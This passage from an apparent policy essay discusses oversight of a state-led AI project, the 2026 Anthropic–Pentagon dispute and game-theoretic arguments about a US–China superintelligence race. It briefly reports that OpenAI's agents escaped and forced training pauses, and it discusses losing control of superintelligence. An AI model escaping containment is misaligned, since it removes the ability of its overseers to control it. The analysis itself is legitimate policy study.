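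Government auditors could also inspect the project. GAO examined Operation Warp Speed while it was still running, but it probably lacks the technical expertise to judge methods of controlling an advanced AI. The proposal therefore calls for a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risk would not also measure it.

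These safeguards would make a state project much safer, and it would face no pressure from domestic rivals to ignore them. But the president would choose the board's members, and might be able to find experts who already agreed with him. Kennedy replaced all the CDC's vaccine advisers, and the public knew because the committee met openly. Few people would notice a similar change on a secret board.

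### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, though it said it had no interest in either of those uses. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree or lose a $200 million contract.

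Copp and Duncan reported in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that defence officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply. In 2020 the government used the act to move vaccine makers ahead of other customers for scarce supplies, which the companies welcomed. Forcing a company to remove limits on its own product would have been quite different. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that nobody had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

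The same law can also support safety testing. In 2023 President Biden used it to require AI companies to share their safety test results with the government, in an order that Trump later revoked. A future state-led programme could use the act to demand safety evidence from companies or to make them proceed despite their own objections, and the law leaves much of that choice to the president.

When the talks failed, Hegseth had the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence contracts. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a different, broader law. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's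 products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

The appeals court found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The judges did not require any sign that Anthropic meant harm. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they found that the company was excluded because it had refused a contract term, not because of its public campaigning on AI safety.

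This dispute is limited evidence about safety testing, because the two sides disagreed over how the military could use a model, not over whether to test it before release. The Pentagon also had a reasonable point that a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do, and that a supplier that objects in the middle of an operation could get people killed. An army can usually solve this problem by buying from another supplier.

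The dispute is more worrying as a sign of how a state sponsor might treat any refusal. In 2020, officials who wanted an early vaccine could complain about the companies but couldn't easily punish them, because the companies owned all six candidates. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, so it could exclude one. The next company asked to remove a safeguard will know what happened to Anthropic and may be less willing to refuse.

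### If a rival gets there first

Americans lost nothing when Russia registered a vaccine before the United States did. Officials who think of advanced AI as a weapon fear a foreign lead, so waiting for tests appears to carry a danger that the FDA never had to weigh. Kupor argued in October that there is "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down.

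Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, show how this reasoning could lead a government to accept an enormous risk in building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Suppose American officials think that if they build it, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it, which could end humanity. They think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that cares above all about its own survival treats these outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead because that carries the lower risk.

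The same approach can be used to decide when to delay release for testing. If more tests would cut the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 5, the government should wait unless the delay gives China more than about a 5 percent chance of getting there first. A country with a two-year lead can spend a few months on testing and still be well ahead, but a country that believes its lead is only a few weeks will be tempted to skip the tests. Officials who want to skip them therefore have a reason to describe the race as close.

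Katzke and Futerman argue that these officials have left out much of the danger. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. But if China believed that, it would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished. Suppose going ahead also carries a 15 percent chance of such a war, independent of the 10 percent chance of losing control. The total risk is then 23.5 percent, and holding back is safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war.

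Secrecy would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and rushing achieves little, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Strict security may also drive away talented researchers and gather the whole project in one place that an enemy could destroy.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a version of their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better whatever the rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

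These numbers are only illustrative, and a government that thought it could win safely would give racing a much higher score. Governments also need evidence to trust each other. iDNES.cz reports that Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that AI needs safety measures, but Katzke and Futerman consider public statements a fairly weak form of commitment. They put more hope in verification, because a superintelligence project would need so much power and equipment that it would be hard to hide.

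The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest at the extremes. If AI improves military power gradually, a country that is a few months behind can catch up, so a delay for testing does little harm. If the first superintelligence would be decisive, racing to build it raises the risk of war. Many officials probably fear something in between, such as a rival having much better hacking tools for several months. That could do serious damage without overturning nuclear deterrence, and the paper says less about this case.

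Skipping tests would not reliably win that smaller contest either. OpenAI lost weeks of training in 2026 to pauses after its agents escaped. An army that adopted an untested system might find during a crisis that the system did not work, or that the enemy knew how to manipulate it. Slow testing is a handicap in a race, which is a good reason to pay for more testers. If the testing is secret, other governments can't rely on the results, as Russia learned when Brazil refused to import Sputnik V.
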